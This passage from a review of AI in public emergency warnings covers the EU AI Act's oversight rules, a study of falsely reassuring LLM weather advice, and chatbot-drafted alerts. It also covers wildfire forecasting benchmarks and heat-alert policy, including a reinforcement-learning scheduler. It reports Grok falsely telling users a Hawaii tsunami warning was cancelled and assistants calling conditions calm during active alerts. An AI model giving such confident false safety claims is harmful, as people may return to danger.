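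Article 14 also covers automation bias, the Act's term for a tendency to rely on a system automatically or too much, whether or not the person had contradicting evidence to overlook. The provider must enable overseers to remain aware of this possible tendency, particularly where the system makes recommendations for a person to decide on.

Article 14 requires oversight that suits the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, but it does not require a person to approve each message. A city might therefore comply by letting an operator halt messages that go out automatically. The choice between that and prior approval would still be up to the city and any national rules on who may send alerts.

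Lim meets the oversight requirement with escalation to an operator, logs of every change, and explanations for users. These should help an operator understand a recommendation and overrule it, but they do less to prevent automation bias. The evidence bundle summarises signals from the system's own models, so an operator who reads nothing else sees the case for the recommendation and no independent evidence against it. A live camera on the river or calls from residents would give the operator something to check it against. The city could then test its staff by mixing faulty drafts with sound ones and counting how many of the faulty ones they catch. Lim leaves how municipal staff adjust their reliance on the system over time to future research.

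Article 14 also concerns only the people assigned to oversee the system. It does not cover the residents who receive the advice, whose trust rose to 4.41 out of 5. Training an operator to be sceptical does not directly help a tenant who takes the absence of a message as proof of safety.

No provider has to meet these duties yet. They were due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date is 2 December 2027. A city that used Climate RADAR to send out rescue crews would have until then to prepare. If it used the system only to advise residents, the high-risk duties would probably not apply under the Commission's draft reading.

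## Language models that advise the public and draft alerts

Lim built Climate RADAR to send warnings to people who had not asked for them. Other people ask a general chat assistant, such as ChatGPT or Grok, whether they are in danger. The assistant may not be connected to official alerts, so it may base its answer on only the season and the current weather.

### Asking an assistant during a warning

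In *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, Fadurudeen (2026) measured how often language models' severe-weather advice is falsely reassuring. Fadurudeen, an independent researcher, got the idea by chance during a flash flood warning in Tucson, Arizona, while testing Stormwise, an assistant he had built to help people prepare for severe weather. For comparison, he also ran a version that received only the season and current conditions. It answered that no alerts were active, although the US National Weather Service had issued two.

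To find out how common this is, he logged alerts as the agency issued them. Over four days in October 2026, a program checked 67 cities every ten minutes. He then built 117 cases, each a record of one place at one moment, which he could replay through different versions of the assistant. An alert was in force in 69 of the cases. Another 32 came from US cities with no alert in force, and 16 came from foreign cities that the agency does not cover.

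Stormwise looks up the user's location, fetches the weather and any official alerts, and passes them to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic. The model must return a main concern, a severity from "none" to "extreme", and a list of steps to take. Fadurudeen compared the full assistant with four reduced versions.

| Version | False reassurance during alerts | Any alarm on quiet cases | "Moderate" or worse on quiet cases |
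|---|---|---|---|
| Full assistant: alerts and detailed prompt | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Alerts and neutral prompt | 0% | 87.5% | 3.1% |
| No alerts, neutral prompt | 37.7% | 96.9% | 46.9% |
| No alerts, told to disclose this | 44.9% | 100% | 46.9% |
| Bare question only | No advice given | No rating given | No rating given |

An answer counted as false reassurance if it denied that there was an alert or a hazard. All 57 such answers described conditions as calm or said there was no immediate threat. None made the more serious claim that there was no alert, as the answer in Tucson had. This may be because the original assistant's instructions included "no active alerts right now" as sample wording, which Fadurudeen removed from the neutral versions.

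Poor advice would have been more common than the 37.7% rate of false reassurance. Without the alerts, the model dealt correctly with the actual hazard in only 17 of 69 answers. Besides the 26 false reassurances, seven answers played down the alert and 19 addressed a different hazard. When given only the question, the model always asked what the user was preparing for, which is harmless but doesn't help someone whose street is flooding.

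Fadurudeen's most surprising result came from telling the model to admit that it could not see live alerts and to refer people to official sources. The model did so in 12 of 69 answers, but it still described the situation as calm in 31 (44.9%), compared with 37.7% without the instruction. That rise could easily be chance, so the instruction probably did no harm, but there is no sign that it helped. Fadurudeen contrasts this with *Failure-Transparent Agents*, a 2026 benchmark in which a similar instruction cut false claims of success from 22.8% to 9.3%. The tools in that benchmark failed in ways that left evidence, whereas a model that never receives an alert has no error message to report.

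### Why data and instructions are separate safeguards

Giving the model the alerts eliminated false reassurance under both prompts, but with the neutral prompt the model still raised some alarm in 28 of the 32 quiet cases. The alerts identify the danger when there is one, but on a quiet day the model receives an empty list and a question about how to prepare. Without guidance on what the empty list means, it tends to name a hazard to prepare for.

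The full assistant's prompt has a one-sentence instruction for this situation, which is to say plainly that there are no active alerts and not to invent urgency. When Fadurudeen added that sentence alone to the neutral prompt, alarms on quiet cases fell from 87.5% to 31.3%. When he removed it from the detailed prompt, they rose only from zero to 3.1%, or one case in 32. Something else in the detailed prompt must also be preventing these alarms, but he has not yet identified it.

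Under the neutral prompt with alerts, 27 of the 28 needless alarms were rated "minor". If people asked 1,000 questions and an alert was in force for 50 of them, then at the rates in the table, a model without alerts would give about 19 false reassurances and 445 needless ratings of "moderate" or worse. With alerts and the neutral prompt, it would give no false reassurances, about 30 needless ratings of "moderate" or worse, and about 800 needless "minor" ratings. Giving the model alert data therefore prevents the dangerous error, while the instructions mostly reduce needless alarms that would teach people to ignore the assistant.

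The instruction can also backfire if the data are missing. If the connection to the Weather Service fails and the software passes on an empty list, a model told to say plainly that there are no alerts will say so even during a tornado warning. Fadurudeen therefore recommends that assistants distinguish "no alert found" from "alerts not checked". Stormwise already does this for foreign cities, which it marks as unsupported.

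The alerts also need checking. All ten tsunami cases in an early version of the dataset turned out to be test messages, which Fadurudeen noticed only because the model identified one as a test. Stormwise does not filter out tests, so it could present one to a user as real. The full assistant returned nothing in three of the 69 alert cases, probably because its answers came close to the length limit.

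### How much weight the study can bear

The study is small and leaves out the worst weather. None of the alerts were rated "extreme", the highest severity, and because Fadurudeen collected them in late October, there were almost none for tornadoes, tropical storms, heat or fire. The computer that logged them was in sleep mode 77% of the time, so it probably missed many short-lived warnings. The 69 alert cases come from only 59 separate events. Even zero false reassurances in 66 answers is compatible with a true rate of up to 5.5%.

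Fadurudeen also labelled all 342 answers to the alert cases himself, with no second rater, although he had built the assistant and entered it in a competition with prize money. Using simple yes-or-no labels at first, he found false reassurance in six of the full assistant's 66 answers, or 9.1%. He then wrote a scheme with seven categories, which reduced the rate to zero. His reason is that the six answers named the real hazard and did not deny it, and he applied the new scheme to every version. His definition of false reassurance still matters, because three of the full assistant's answers played down the alert under the final labels, and someone who received one during a flood might not care whether it was classed as false reassurance.

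He acknowledges these problems and the failure of a shortcut, an automated search for reassuring phrases that found only 4 of the 57 false reassurances. By that measure, the disclosure instruction cut the rate from 21.7% to 5.8%, so a developer who relied on the search would have shipped a fix that did nothing.

The study did not score the advice itself. The full assistant receives each alert's headline, severity, urgency and area, but not the official instructions, so the model itself generates the protective actions in its answers. The study shows that the model detected the alerts, but not that the steps it listed would have kept anyone safe.

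### What chatbots told people about a tsunami

At 1:25 p.m. Hawaii time on 29 July 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula. By 2:43 p.m. the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center had issued a warning for all of Hawaii, with waves of 3 to 10 feet expected in exposed harbours, according to Businger (2025), an atmospheric scientist at the University of Hawaii.

That evening, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, told users that the centre had cancelled the warning at 3:23 p.m. "No impacts occurred – Hawaii is safe," one reply read. The waves had not yet arrived by then, and the centre kept its warning in force until after 10:30 p.m., when it downgraded the warning to an advisory. The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025), a reprint of a report by the San Francisco news site SFGATE, gives these details. Beaty (2025), in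 *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here’s how to fix that*, also reports that Grok wrongly told users the alerts were cancelled.

Grok's false cancellation is worse than the calm answers in Fadurudeen's study. Someone who gets a vague answer and then hears a siren will probably believe the siren. But the false cancellation included an agency, a time and a reason, so even a person who knows about the warning may conclude that it is over and go back to the beach. Grok was also inconsistent, and four minutes after the false claim it correctly told another user that evacuations were under way.

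Users reported similar errors in Google's AI overviews, the generated summaries above search results. One critic, who called the text "dangerously wrong", had prompted the overview by adding "+ai" to the search, so it is unclear how many ordinary searchers saw the same thing. Google had said in May that it set an even higher bar for showing information from reliable sources on high-stakes queries. Its spokesperson, Ned Adriance, replied that Search updates automatically and now had a dedicated alert feature for the tsunami, but did not address whether the earlier answers were wrong. X did not respond to SFGATE. Grok replied "We'll improve accuracy" to one complaint, but this was generated text, not a commitment by the company.

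These reports show that the errors happened, but not how many people saw them or whether anyone acted on them. The tsunami passed without major damage, so the episode doesn't show how much harm such answers would do in a worse one. Google's alert feature points to a sensible remedy, which is to show the official warning when one is in force instead of a software-written summary.

### Can a language model judge the danger itself?

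Instead of relying on someone else's forecast, a language model could estimate the risk itself from weather data. Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested this for wildfires in *AI4Fire*. Each of their 386 test items gives a place, a date and 121 numbers on weather and land conditions, drawn from a dataset covering the Mediterranean. The model must give the probability that a wildfire of at least 30 hectares will start there that day, and a yes-or-no answer. Fires followed in 33.9% of the items, far more often than in reality, because the dataset leaves out most days without fires.

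Zhao and colleagues use three main measures. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well a model ranks items from most to least dangerous. Recall is another name for probability of detection, and precision is one minus the false alarm ratio. Lowering the alert threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision, and AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random ranking scores about 0.34. Because only the order matters, a model can score well even if all its probabilities are ten times too low.

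Lim also reported expected calibration error, which does depend on the probabilities. Zhao and colleagues sort the forecasts into ten bins, from 0–10% to 90–100%, and measure the gap in each bin between the forecasts and the share of items that burned. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more forecasts.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a fire counts as 1 and no fire as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if a fire follows and 0.64 if not. Better ranking and better calibration both improve the score. Someone who answered 33.9% every time would score 0.224.

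| Forecaster | AUPRC | Calibration error | Brier score | Items called "fire" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.697 | 0.169 | 0.193 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.688 | 0.222 | 0.230 | 6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.620 | 0.279 | 0.281 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.613 | 0.154 | 0.206 | 22% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.528 | 0.218 | 0.248 | 26% |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.485 | 0.326 | 0.320 | 68% |
| Average for the calendar month | 0.555 | 0.037 | 0.182 | |

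Four of the six models have a worse Brier score than a constant forecast of 33.9%, and all six score worse than a forecast of the average for the calendar month. A simple temperature rule ranks the items better than four of the six models, with an AUPRC of 0.654. A conventional statistical model, trained on 19,504 earlier examples with the same 121 numbers, reaches 0.851.

The last column, the share of items each model called "fire", matters most to anyone setting an alert threshold. It ranges from 0% to 100% across the 35 models that Zhao and colleagues tested. Amazon's Nova Micro and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B never predicted a fire, and two of Google's small Gemma 3 models always did. An agency that sent an alert whenever its model answered "yes" would never warn anyone if it used Nova Micro or Llama 3.1 8B, and would warn everyone every day if it used either of those Gemma models.

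Using the stated probability instead of the yes-or-no answer does not solve this. GPT-6 Astra gave 355 of the 386 items a probability of 10% or below, and 29% of those burned. That is about 103 of the 131 fires in the sample, so an agency that warned people only when the probability was above 10% would have missed at least three quarters of them.

The models may have given low probabilities partly because the prompt did not include how common fires were in the sample. Such probabilities would make sense for ordinary days, when fires are rarer. When Zhao and colleagues added a line giving the 33.9% rate, Astra's calibration error fell from 0.279 to 0.025, and it predicted fire for 25% of items instead of 4%. But Qwen3-VL hardly changed, and Llama 4 Maverick's share of fire predictions rose from 26% to 68%, twice the true rate. A working agency also knows only the past fire rate when it makes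 a forecast.

An agency could instead correct for a model's past errors when it sets its threshold, but this works only while the model and the wording of the question stay the same. When Zhao and colleagues rephrased the question without changing the data, the share of cases that Claude Opus 4.8 called "fire" dropped from 22% to 1%. The ranking also had a different leader for each of three versions of the question. Rewriting a sentence in the prompt could therefore invalidate a threshold, as the missing flood boards did in Ryde, but without any visible sign.

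Zhao and colleagues tested the models without worked examples or extra reasoning, so other set-ups might perform better. They cite FireScope, a separate system in which step-by-step reasoning improved predictions of wildfire risk. For now, though, an agency with historical records would do better to train a conventional model to estimate the danger and use a language model only to word the message.

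### Officials who draft with chatbots

Some officials already use chatbots to advise the public and draft alerts. In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias came ashore on the Gulf Coast as a Category 3 storm, a county emergency manager in Alabama published an inaccurate graphic, made with a chatbot, of where a "sting jet" of high winds might threaten the coast. Grist heard about it from Laura Myers, director of the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety, who had heard about it from a meteorologist in the state. According to Myers, the manager wanted local people to focus on the risk in his county, and the chatbot produced what he asked for. Grist did not report whether anyone acted on the graphic.

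Forecasters make such mistakes too. Mellen reports in *‘Whata Bod’* that in January 2026 the National Weather Service's office in Missoula posted a wind map of Camas Prairie, Idaho, showing nonexistent towns named "Orangeotild" and "Whata Bod". A spokeswoman told The Washington Post that the office had used AI to make the base map and had quickly corrected it. The agency said that AI is not commonly used for public-facing content, "nor is its use prohibited". Anyone who lives near Camas Prairie could spot a made-up town, but a misplaced band of high wind looks as convincing as a correct one, so it took a meteorologist to find the error in Alabama.

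Most emergency agencies do not permit staff to use generative AI, Grist reports, but the experts it interviewed were certain that many staff use it anyway. Sarah Miller, who teaches emergency management, says they use personal or free accounts. Jeannette Sutton, a disaster researcher at the University at Albany, says that people in her training sessions often show her good alerts they drafted in seconds with ChatGPT or Gemini. Nobody has counted how many staff use these tools. A ban that staff ignore may be worse than permission with rules, because the agency keeps no record of the prompt and cannot trace a mistake to its source.

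### What hurried people leave out

Officials turn to chatbots because writing an alert in an emergency is hard. The person writing may also be answering the phone and the radio, and must fit the same message into several formats. PreventionWeb lists 90-character and 360-character phone alerts, broadcast messages, commercial mass messaging and social media.

Researchers who study warnings recommend that a message say who is sending it, what the hazard is, where it is, what to do, and when. A large majority of US phone alerts omit at least one of these, according to *Content Mapping*, by Sutton, Walpole and colleagues. The omissions matter because people who lack information look for it before they act.

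San Juan County, New Mexico, sent such an alert when the San Juan River flooded. Grist gave the text to Sutton, who used a model from EM1 to revise it. EM1 makes AI software for emergency managers and trained the model on her research.

| | The county's alert | The revision |
|---|---|---|
| Who is warning | Missing | San Juan County |
| Hazard | "Breeched banks", water rising | Floodwater rising |
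| Where, and for whom | Missing | Two blanks to fill in |
| What to do | "EVACUATE NOW"; McGee Park is open | "LEAVE NOW for higher ground"; keep out of floodwater; McGee Park is open |
| Where to get updates | Missing | A blank to fill in |

The revision is clearly better because it tells people how to leave safely and corrects the spelling of "breached". But it leaves blank the location of the flood and the area to evacuate, the two facts residents most needed. The model was right to leave them blank, since the original did not contain them and an invented street name could send people into the water. The software can show a hurried official which facts are missing, but the official has to supply them.

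The comparison is also slightly unfair to the county. Its message is about 90 characters, which suggests its author wrote it for the shortest phone format. The revision is about 240 characters and would not fit that format.

Using a language model to make an alert clearer does not correct a wrong decision about what people should do. After a wildfire in 2017, heavy rain threatened Montecito, California, with mudslides. Santa Barbara County told people in its voluntary evacuation zone to "stay alert to changing conditions and be prepared to leave immediately". According to Grist, most of them should already have been leaving, and the mudslide killed 23 people.

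Officials can also get help without AI from *The Warning Lexicon* (Sutton, Olson and Waugh, 2023), which provides ready-made statements about each hazard's impacts and the matching protective actions. In an experiment reported in *The Complete Message is the Best Message* (Sutton, Olson and colleagues, 2025), people who read alerts built from this lexicon understood and believed them more, and felt more able to act, than people who read alerts written in the usual way. This held even when the usual alerts were complete, so the consistent format itself seems to help.

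In December testimony, Sutton (2025) described neighbouring jurisdictions that use different terms for similar evacuation instructions, such as "voluntary evacuation" and "evacuation warning". The wording could diverge further if every county prompts its own chatbot, which is a reason for caution about chatbots that compose each message afresh. A model that has to choose from the lexicon's statements would avoid this. Guidehouse's *Harnessing AI with Emergency Alerts and Warnings* describes a similar trial, in which researchers at the consultancy gave a model the lexicon's rules and the character limits and had it check whether the user's information was incomplete.

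### What tests of drafted alerts found

EM1's executives claim that their model is already better than almost any human emergency manager. The company ran the tests behind that claim itself.

In *CrisiText*, Gonella, Campedelli and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to write about 100,000 warning messages for almost 18,000 emergencies drawn from archives of US public alerts and terrorist attacks. They gave the model official safety instructions from FEMA, the US emergency management agency, and expert guidelines on tone. They also had it write about 300,000 deliberately flawed messages for training other models.

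Two experts in crisis communication reviewed 1,000 of the good messages. They found wrong advice in five and made small edits to 38, such as changing "loud explosion" to "explosion". At that 0.5% error rate, about eight of the Environment Agency's flood messages from the last two months of 2024 would have contained wrong advice. Tired officials may well have a higher error rate, but the study did not test them. Gonella and colleagues also acknowledge that they did little to check factual accuracy, so a message could have passed the review with sound advice for the wrong place.

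They then trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the messages. To see how it would handle an unfamiliar emergency, they trained it on two types, such as attacks and tornadoes, and tested it on a third, such as winter weather. The model described the new hazard about equally well with or without FEMA's instructions, but its advice was closer to the reference messages when it had the instructions. Another language model, used as a judge, preferred the messages from the model with instructions in 63% to 74% of comparisons. A city that wants sound advice for a rare hazard should therefore give the model the official instructions and not rely on what it learned in training.

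Gonella and colleagues also trained a model to repair bad drafts, which is close to what EM1's software did for San Juan County. The judge rated the repaired version's advice better in 85% of comparisons. In another 13%, it rated the original's advice better, and the original's only flaw was its tone, so the repair may sometimes have damaged correct advice.

Automated scores would be a poor way to catch that. On standard measures of how closely a text resembles a good message, drafts with wrong advice and a proper tone scored slightly higher than drafts with correct advice and a poor tone, because the measures depend mostly on familiar wording. Fadurudeen's phrase search failed for a related reason, since false reassurance is not always phrased in the expected words.

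Translation can introduce further errors, and an official who cannot read the language of a draft has to approve it without checking it themselves. *Generative AI translations in high-stakes emergency messaging* (2026) reports that the National Weather Service used generative AI to translate warnings into five languages until it stopped translating in April 2025. The paper says the AI replaced a human process that the agency considered slow and prone to error. *CrisiLangs* (2026), a follow-up to CrisiText, proposes training a model to write warnings directly in each of five languages, because crisis messages are sensitive to errors in automatic translation. Native speakers translated and adapted its example warnings.

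### Who can judge a draft

The case for using AI to draft alerts is strongest for people who rarely write them. Rob Dale, a former meteorologist who runs emergency management in Ingham County, Michigan, thinks AI would probably do a better job than someone who sent one alert 15 years ago and now has a chemical plume approaching. Dale has drafted practice alerts with AI, and he would let a chatbot draft a real one as long as he controlled whether it went out.

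But human approval protects the public only if the approver can recognise a bad draft. Dale is trained to do that, but the person in his example probably is not. Experts told Grist that an inexperienced manager rushing out an alert will not know how to evaluate a chatbot's output. The people who benefit most from the help are therefore least able to check it, and they have less reason to doubt a fluent draft than a clumsy one of their own. Faster drafting could also lead agencies to send more alerts, which might increase warning fatigue.

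Any official can confirm that the place names are real, that the shelter is open and that no blanks remain, but other checks need a specialist. A meteorologist found the error in the hurricane graphic in Alabama only after the county had published it. EM1's customers, about a hundred agencies and school districts, have so far avoided this problem by using its software only for plans and internal preparations, when there is still time to ask a specialist.

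## Heat alerts set by an index, and a proposal to learn when to send them

Officials have more time to check a message about heat than about most other hazards. The US National Weather Service typically issues a heat alert 12 to 48 hours ahead, according to *Heat alerts and emergency department utilization* (Luque-García, Enaworu and colleagues, 2026). The alert is either a heat advisory or a more severe heat warning. US death certificates list heat as an underlying or contributing cause in over 1,220 deaths a year on average, and the National Weather Service cautions that this count may miss some deaths.

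People can usually tell that it is hot without an alert. An alert helps if it makes them change their plans or if it starts services that respond to the heat. In San Diego County, California, an advisory or warning activates a county plan to open cooling facilities and contact people at high risk.

### The heat index

The traditional risk index for these alerts is the heat index, which combines temperature and humidity into an estimate of how hot the air feels. Humidity matters because sweat cools the body by evaporating, and it evaporates more slowly in damp air. If T is the temperature in °F and R is the relative humidity in per cent, the Weather Service's formula is:

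HI = −42.379 + 2.04901523T + 10.14333127R − 0.22475541TR − 0.00683783T² − 0.05481717R² + 0.00122874T²R + 0.00085282TR² − 0.00000199T²R²

The meteorologist Lans Rothfusz obtained it in 1990 by fitting a curve to an earlier model of how people feel heat in the shade, so the individual coefficients have no physical meaning. For 95°F and 50% humidity, the nine terms in order are:

−42.379 + 194.656 + 507.167 − 1,067.588 − 61.711 − 137.043 + 554.469 + 202.545 − 44.899 = 105.2

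The air therefore feels like about 105°F. At the same temperature, the index is 99°F at 40% humidity and 113°F at 60%, so a humidity forecast that is off by ten percentage points can change the index by six to eight degrees.

An office with no local criteria is supposed to issue an alert when the heat index reaches 100°F in northern states or 105°F in southern ones, according to Considine, Nethery and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Heat Alert Issuance with Reinforcement Learning*. In a southern state, 95°F and 50% humidity would just qualify. At 49% humidity, a difference nobody could feel, the index would be 104.5°F and the office would not issue an alert.

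The index seems to measure something relevant to health. *Summer Heat and Mortality in New York City* (Metzger, Ito and Matte, 2009) compared several weather measures with the city's daily deaths from natural causes over ten summers. The maximum heat index predicted deaths better than temperature alone. The best model used the index's value on the same day and each of the previous three days, so a threshold based on a single day leaves out the effect of earlier heat.

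The index also requires a good humidity forecast. Pasche, Wider and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Deep-Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events*, found that three AI weather models lacked variables needed to assess the humid heatwave in South Asia in April 2023. When the researchers used a substitute variable, the models underestimated the highest danger levels over Bangladesh. An agency that adopted such a model for its good average scores could fail to send alerts on the most dangerous days.

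### From fixed thresholds to HeatRisk

Until 2016, the alert threshold in San Diego County was a forecast maximum temperature that varied by month and between four zones, from the coast to the desert. In 2017 the National Weather Service replaced this threshold with HeatRisk, an index with five levels. HeatRisk accounts for how unusual the temperature is for the place, how much heat remains overnight, how long the hot spell lasts and how used to heat people are at that time of year. The Weather Service built it by combining local temperature data with health-based thresholds from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which had linked heat to deaths from all causes.

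Each level has its own advice, in outline as follows:

| Level | Who is at risk | Main advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0, green | Almost nobody | No special precautions |
| 1, yellow (minor) | People extremely sensitive to heat | Drink more, use shade, open windows at night |
| 2, orange (moderate) | Most people sensitive to heat | Move outdoor activity to cooler hours, stay somewhere cool |
| 3, red (major) | Anyone without cooling or enough water | Avoid the midday sun, use air conditioning or go somewhere that has it |
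| 4, magenta (extreme) | Anyone without cooling or enough water, with little relief at night | As for red, but stay cool overnight too and check on neighbours |

These levels fit the cost-loss rule better than a single threshold, because the advice at the lower levels takes almost no effort or money and is worth following even when the risk is small. The advice at the top two levels is harder to follow, since someone without air conditioning needs a cool place to go and a way to get there.

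The two systems can rate the same afternoon differently. At 95°F and 50% humidity, the heat index is 105°F whether it is early June or mid-August, and whether it is the first hot day or the fifth. HeatRisk can rate the June day higher because people have not yet adapted, and the fifth day higher because homes have had no chance to cool. This is an improvement, but a HeatRisk level is harder to verify by hand than "above 105°F", which an official can check with a thermometer and a humidity reading.

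Neither index includes air pollution. Mock, Nethery and colleagues (2025), in *Excess risk of heat-related hospitalization associated with temperature and PM2.5*, studied Americans over 65 and found that a rise in temperature from its median to its 95th percentile increased the odds of admission for heat illness by 5%. When fine-particle pollution also rose from its median to its 95th percentile, the odds increased by 9%, so a hot, smoky day warrants somewhat more concern than its colour indicates.

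### What forecasters may change

Local offices can replace the national default criteria with their own. Considine and colleagues note that the offices' discretion also strongly affects whether an alert goes out on a particular day. For instance, a forecaster could issue an alert on the first hot weekend of the year even if the heat index is slightly below the threshold.

Considine and colleagues counted 40,387 heat alerts that offices issued in 761 populous counties between 2006 and 2016, counting one alert per county per day. About 17% of the alerts fell on days outside the hottest 10% for the county, and 74% of the days within the hottest 10% had no alert. If those hottest days were the events to detect, the probability of detection would be 26% and the false alarm ratio about 17%.

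It would be unfair to call this a failure rate, because many of the hottest 10% of days in a cool county are only pleasantly warm. Forecast error also explains some of the mismatch, since offices decide on alerts using the forecast, while the comparison uses the weather that followed. The differences between places are more worrying. An analysis by Hondula, Balling and colleagues (2022), which Considine and colleagues cite, suggests that the geographical pattern of alerts does not match the health risk from heat very well.

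### Do heat alerts save lives?

Comparing deaths on days with and without alerts gives the wrong answer about whether alerts save lives, because alerts go out on hotter days, when more people die. Suppose a city has 50 deaths on an ordinary summer day and would have 60 on a very hot day without an alert. If an alert prevents two of them, the hot day has 58 deaths. The comparison then shows eight more deaths on the day with an alert, even though the alert saved two lives.

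To estimate the effect of heat alerts, researchers need hot days without alerts that are otherwise similar to days with them. Forecast errors provide some. A day that reaches 103°F will have an alert if forecasters expected 106°F, but may not have one if they expected 101°F. In *Effectiveness of National Weather Service heat alerts in preventing mortality* (2018), Kate Weinberger and three colleagues used such pairs of days to estimate how alerts affected deaths in 20 US cities between 2001 and 2006.

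The alerts were not associated with lower mortality, according to a summary in the 2026 review *Global Warming and the Elderly*. The exception was Philadelphia, where they appeared to save 45 lives a year, as reported in Philadelphia magazine's *Philly’s Heat Warning System Saved 45 Lives Last Year*. The "Last Year" in the headline is misleading, because the data end in 2006. A benefit in one of 20 cities is also weak evidence, because if alerts did nothing anywhere, there would still be about a 40% chance of at least one city appearing to benefit at the usual level of statistical significance. However, the magazine credits the measures the city takes when an alert goes out, so Philadelphia may respond better than other cities.

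Later studies looked at illness as well as death. Weinberger, Wu and colleagues (2021) compared days with the same heat index and month in 2,817 counties, using records of people aged 65 and over in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme. They found more admissions for heat stroke and fluid disorders on alert days, and suggested that alerts make people more aware of their symptoms and quicker to seek care.

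Luque-García and colleagues found something similar in 443,106 emergency visits to two San Diego hospitals. After they adjusted for the day's temperature, advisories were associated with 2.1% more visits overall and 21.8% more visits for heat-related conditions. Warnings were associated with 12.7% more visits by people aged 65 and over. The alerts may have worked by bringing people in early with mild symptoms. Or forecasters may have chosen days that were dangerous in ways the maximum temperature does not capture, such as those with hot nights. The results held when the researchers also adjusted for humidity and the previous three days' temperatures, which makes the second explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

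Older evidence is more favourable. *Are heat warning systems effective?* (Toloo, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 15 studies, six of which reported fewer heat deaths after a warning system began. Such comparisons can mislead because cities often set up a system after a disastrous summer, and deaths would probably have fallen the next year anyway. The spread of air conditioning could also explain some of the drop.

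Weak evidence of a benefit is not a reason to stop sending alerts. One study in the review put the cost of a system at $210,000 and valued the 117 lives it saved at $468 million, or $4 million each. At that valuation, saving one life would have more than covered the system's cost.

The matched comparisons also provide little evidence about extreme heat, because they depend on finding similar days with and without an alert. Most of those days are near the threshold, since nearly every office issues an alert on the worst days. A study could therefore find no benefit on borderline days even if alerts saved many lives in extreme heat.

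Comparing alert days also leaves out the people harmed by heat on days below the alert threshold. *Global Warming and the Elderly* reports that 58.2% of heat-related deaths in Shanghai occurred on days without a warning, when the threshold was 35°C. Moderately hot days are less deadly than extreme ones, but there are many more of them. Lowering the threshold would mean warnings on more of the days when these deaths occur, but the more frequent alerts could cause some warning fatigue.

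### A policy that learns which days to choose

If each alert weakens the next, an agency should save its alerts for the days when they help most. Considine and colleagues proposed finding those days with reinforcement learning. In this method, software tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The policy is meant to maximize the total reward.

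On each of 152 days from May to September, the software decides whether to issue an alert in a county. It bases this decision on information called the state, which includes how hot the day is by the county's standards, how much hotter it is than the previous three days, the date, and whether it is a weekend. The state also includes whether there was an alert yesterday, how many there were in the past 14 days, and how many remain in the seasonal budget. The software cannot exceed this budget, which equals the number of alerts the Weather Service actually issued in that county that summer.

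The reward rises as the expected number of hospital admissions falls. For each day, a statistical model estimates the admission rate as

λ × (1 − a × τ)

where λ is the rate expected without an alert, a is 1 if there is an alert and 0 if not, and τ is the share of admissions that an alert prevents. If λ is 20 admissions and τ is 1%, an alert prevents 0.2 of an admission. Both λ and τ vary with the county and the state, and τ falls after recent alerts.

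A hypothetical example shows why the timing of alerts matters. A county has two alerts left and expects three hot days. An alert would prevent 0.20 admissions on Monday, 0.20 on Tuesday and 0.16 on Friday, but only half as many if there was also an alert the day before. Sending the alerts on Monday and Tuesday prevents 0.30 admissions, while sending them on Monday and Friday prevents 0.36. A fixed threshold can't produce the better schedule, because any threshold low enough to trigger an alert on Friday, the mildest day, would also trigger one on Tuesday.

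### Testing it without the public

Trying thousands of poor policies on real people would be unacceptable, so Considine and colleagues built a simulator. Because alerts cannot change the weather, the team could replay the weather of real summers exactly and had to estimate only hospital admissions. They fitted the admissions model to Medicare records, heat alerts and weather from 761 counties between 2006 and 2016.

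They counted admissions for septicaemia, peripheral vascular disease, urinary tract infections and diabetes with complications, all of which earlier research had linked to extreme heat. They left out heat stroke and fluid disorders because of the 2021 finding that admissions for these rise on alert days. If they had included them, the software might have learned to avoid alerts because alerts lead more people to go to hospital.

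The policies came from 30 counties with at least 75 alerts each. The software trained on eight summers, with extra weather data from other counties in the same climate zone, and the researchers held back 2007, 2011 and 2015 for the test. Four standard algorithms at first did worse than actual practice because they used up their alerts too early in the summer. Considine and colleagues then barred alerts on days below a heat threshold that they tuned for each county, and all four did better than actual practice.

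| Policy | Median difference from actual practice |
|---|---|
| Best learned policy, hot days only | +0.042 |
| Alert on every day above a tuned local threshold | +0.030 |
| Alert on the hottest days, known in advance | +0.022 |
| Random days | −0.015 |
| Same learning algorithm, any day | −0.063 |
| National default thresholds | −0.286 |

Every policy in the table had the same alert budget. The best learned policy tended to issue alerts earlier in the summer than forecasters did, and in shorter runs. Its median was higher than that of a policy with perfect knowledge of the hottest days, although the perfect-knowledge policy improved on actual practice more consistently across counties. The last row shows that forecasters' local criteria and judgement did much better than the national defaults.

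These gains are all very small. The reward measures each day's admissions relative to the summer's normal rate, so a gain of 0.042 is about 4% of one average day's admissions, spread over a whole summer. Considine and colleagues estimate that the policy would prevent 222 admissions a year if it ran in every US county. Their approximate 95% interval runs from 1,131 fewer admissions to 491 more, so the national benefit could be zero even within the simulator.

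A stricter test reduced the advantage further. Considine and colleagues trained the best algorithm on data from 2006 to 2013 and tested it on the next three summers, since an agency would have to use past data to guide future alerts. The median gain fell to 0.007 and was no longer statistically significant. In 2016 the learned policy did slightly worse than actual practice. The researchers argue that this test is too pessimistic because an agency would retrain the policy every year, a reasonable argument that has not been tested.

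### What the simulator takes for granted

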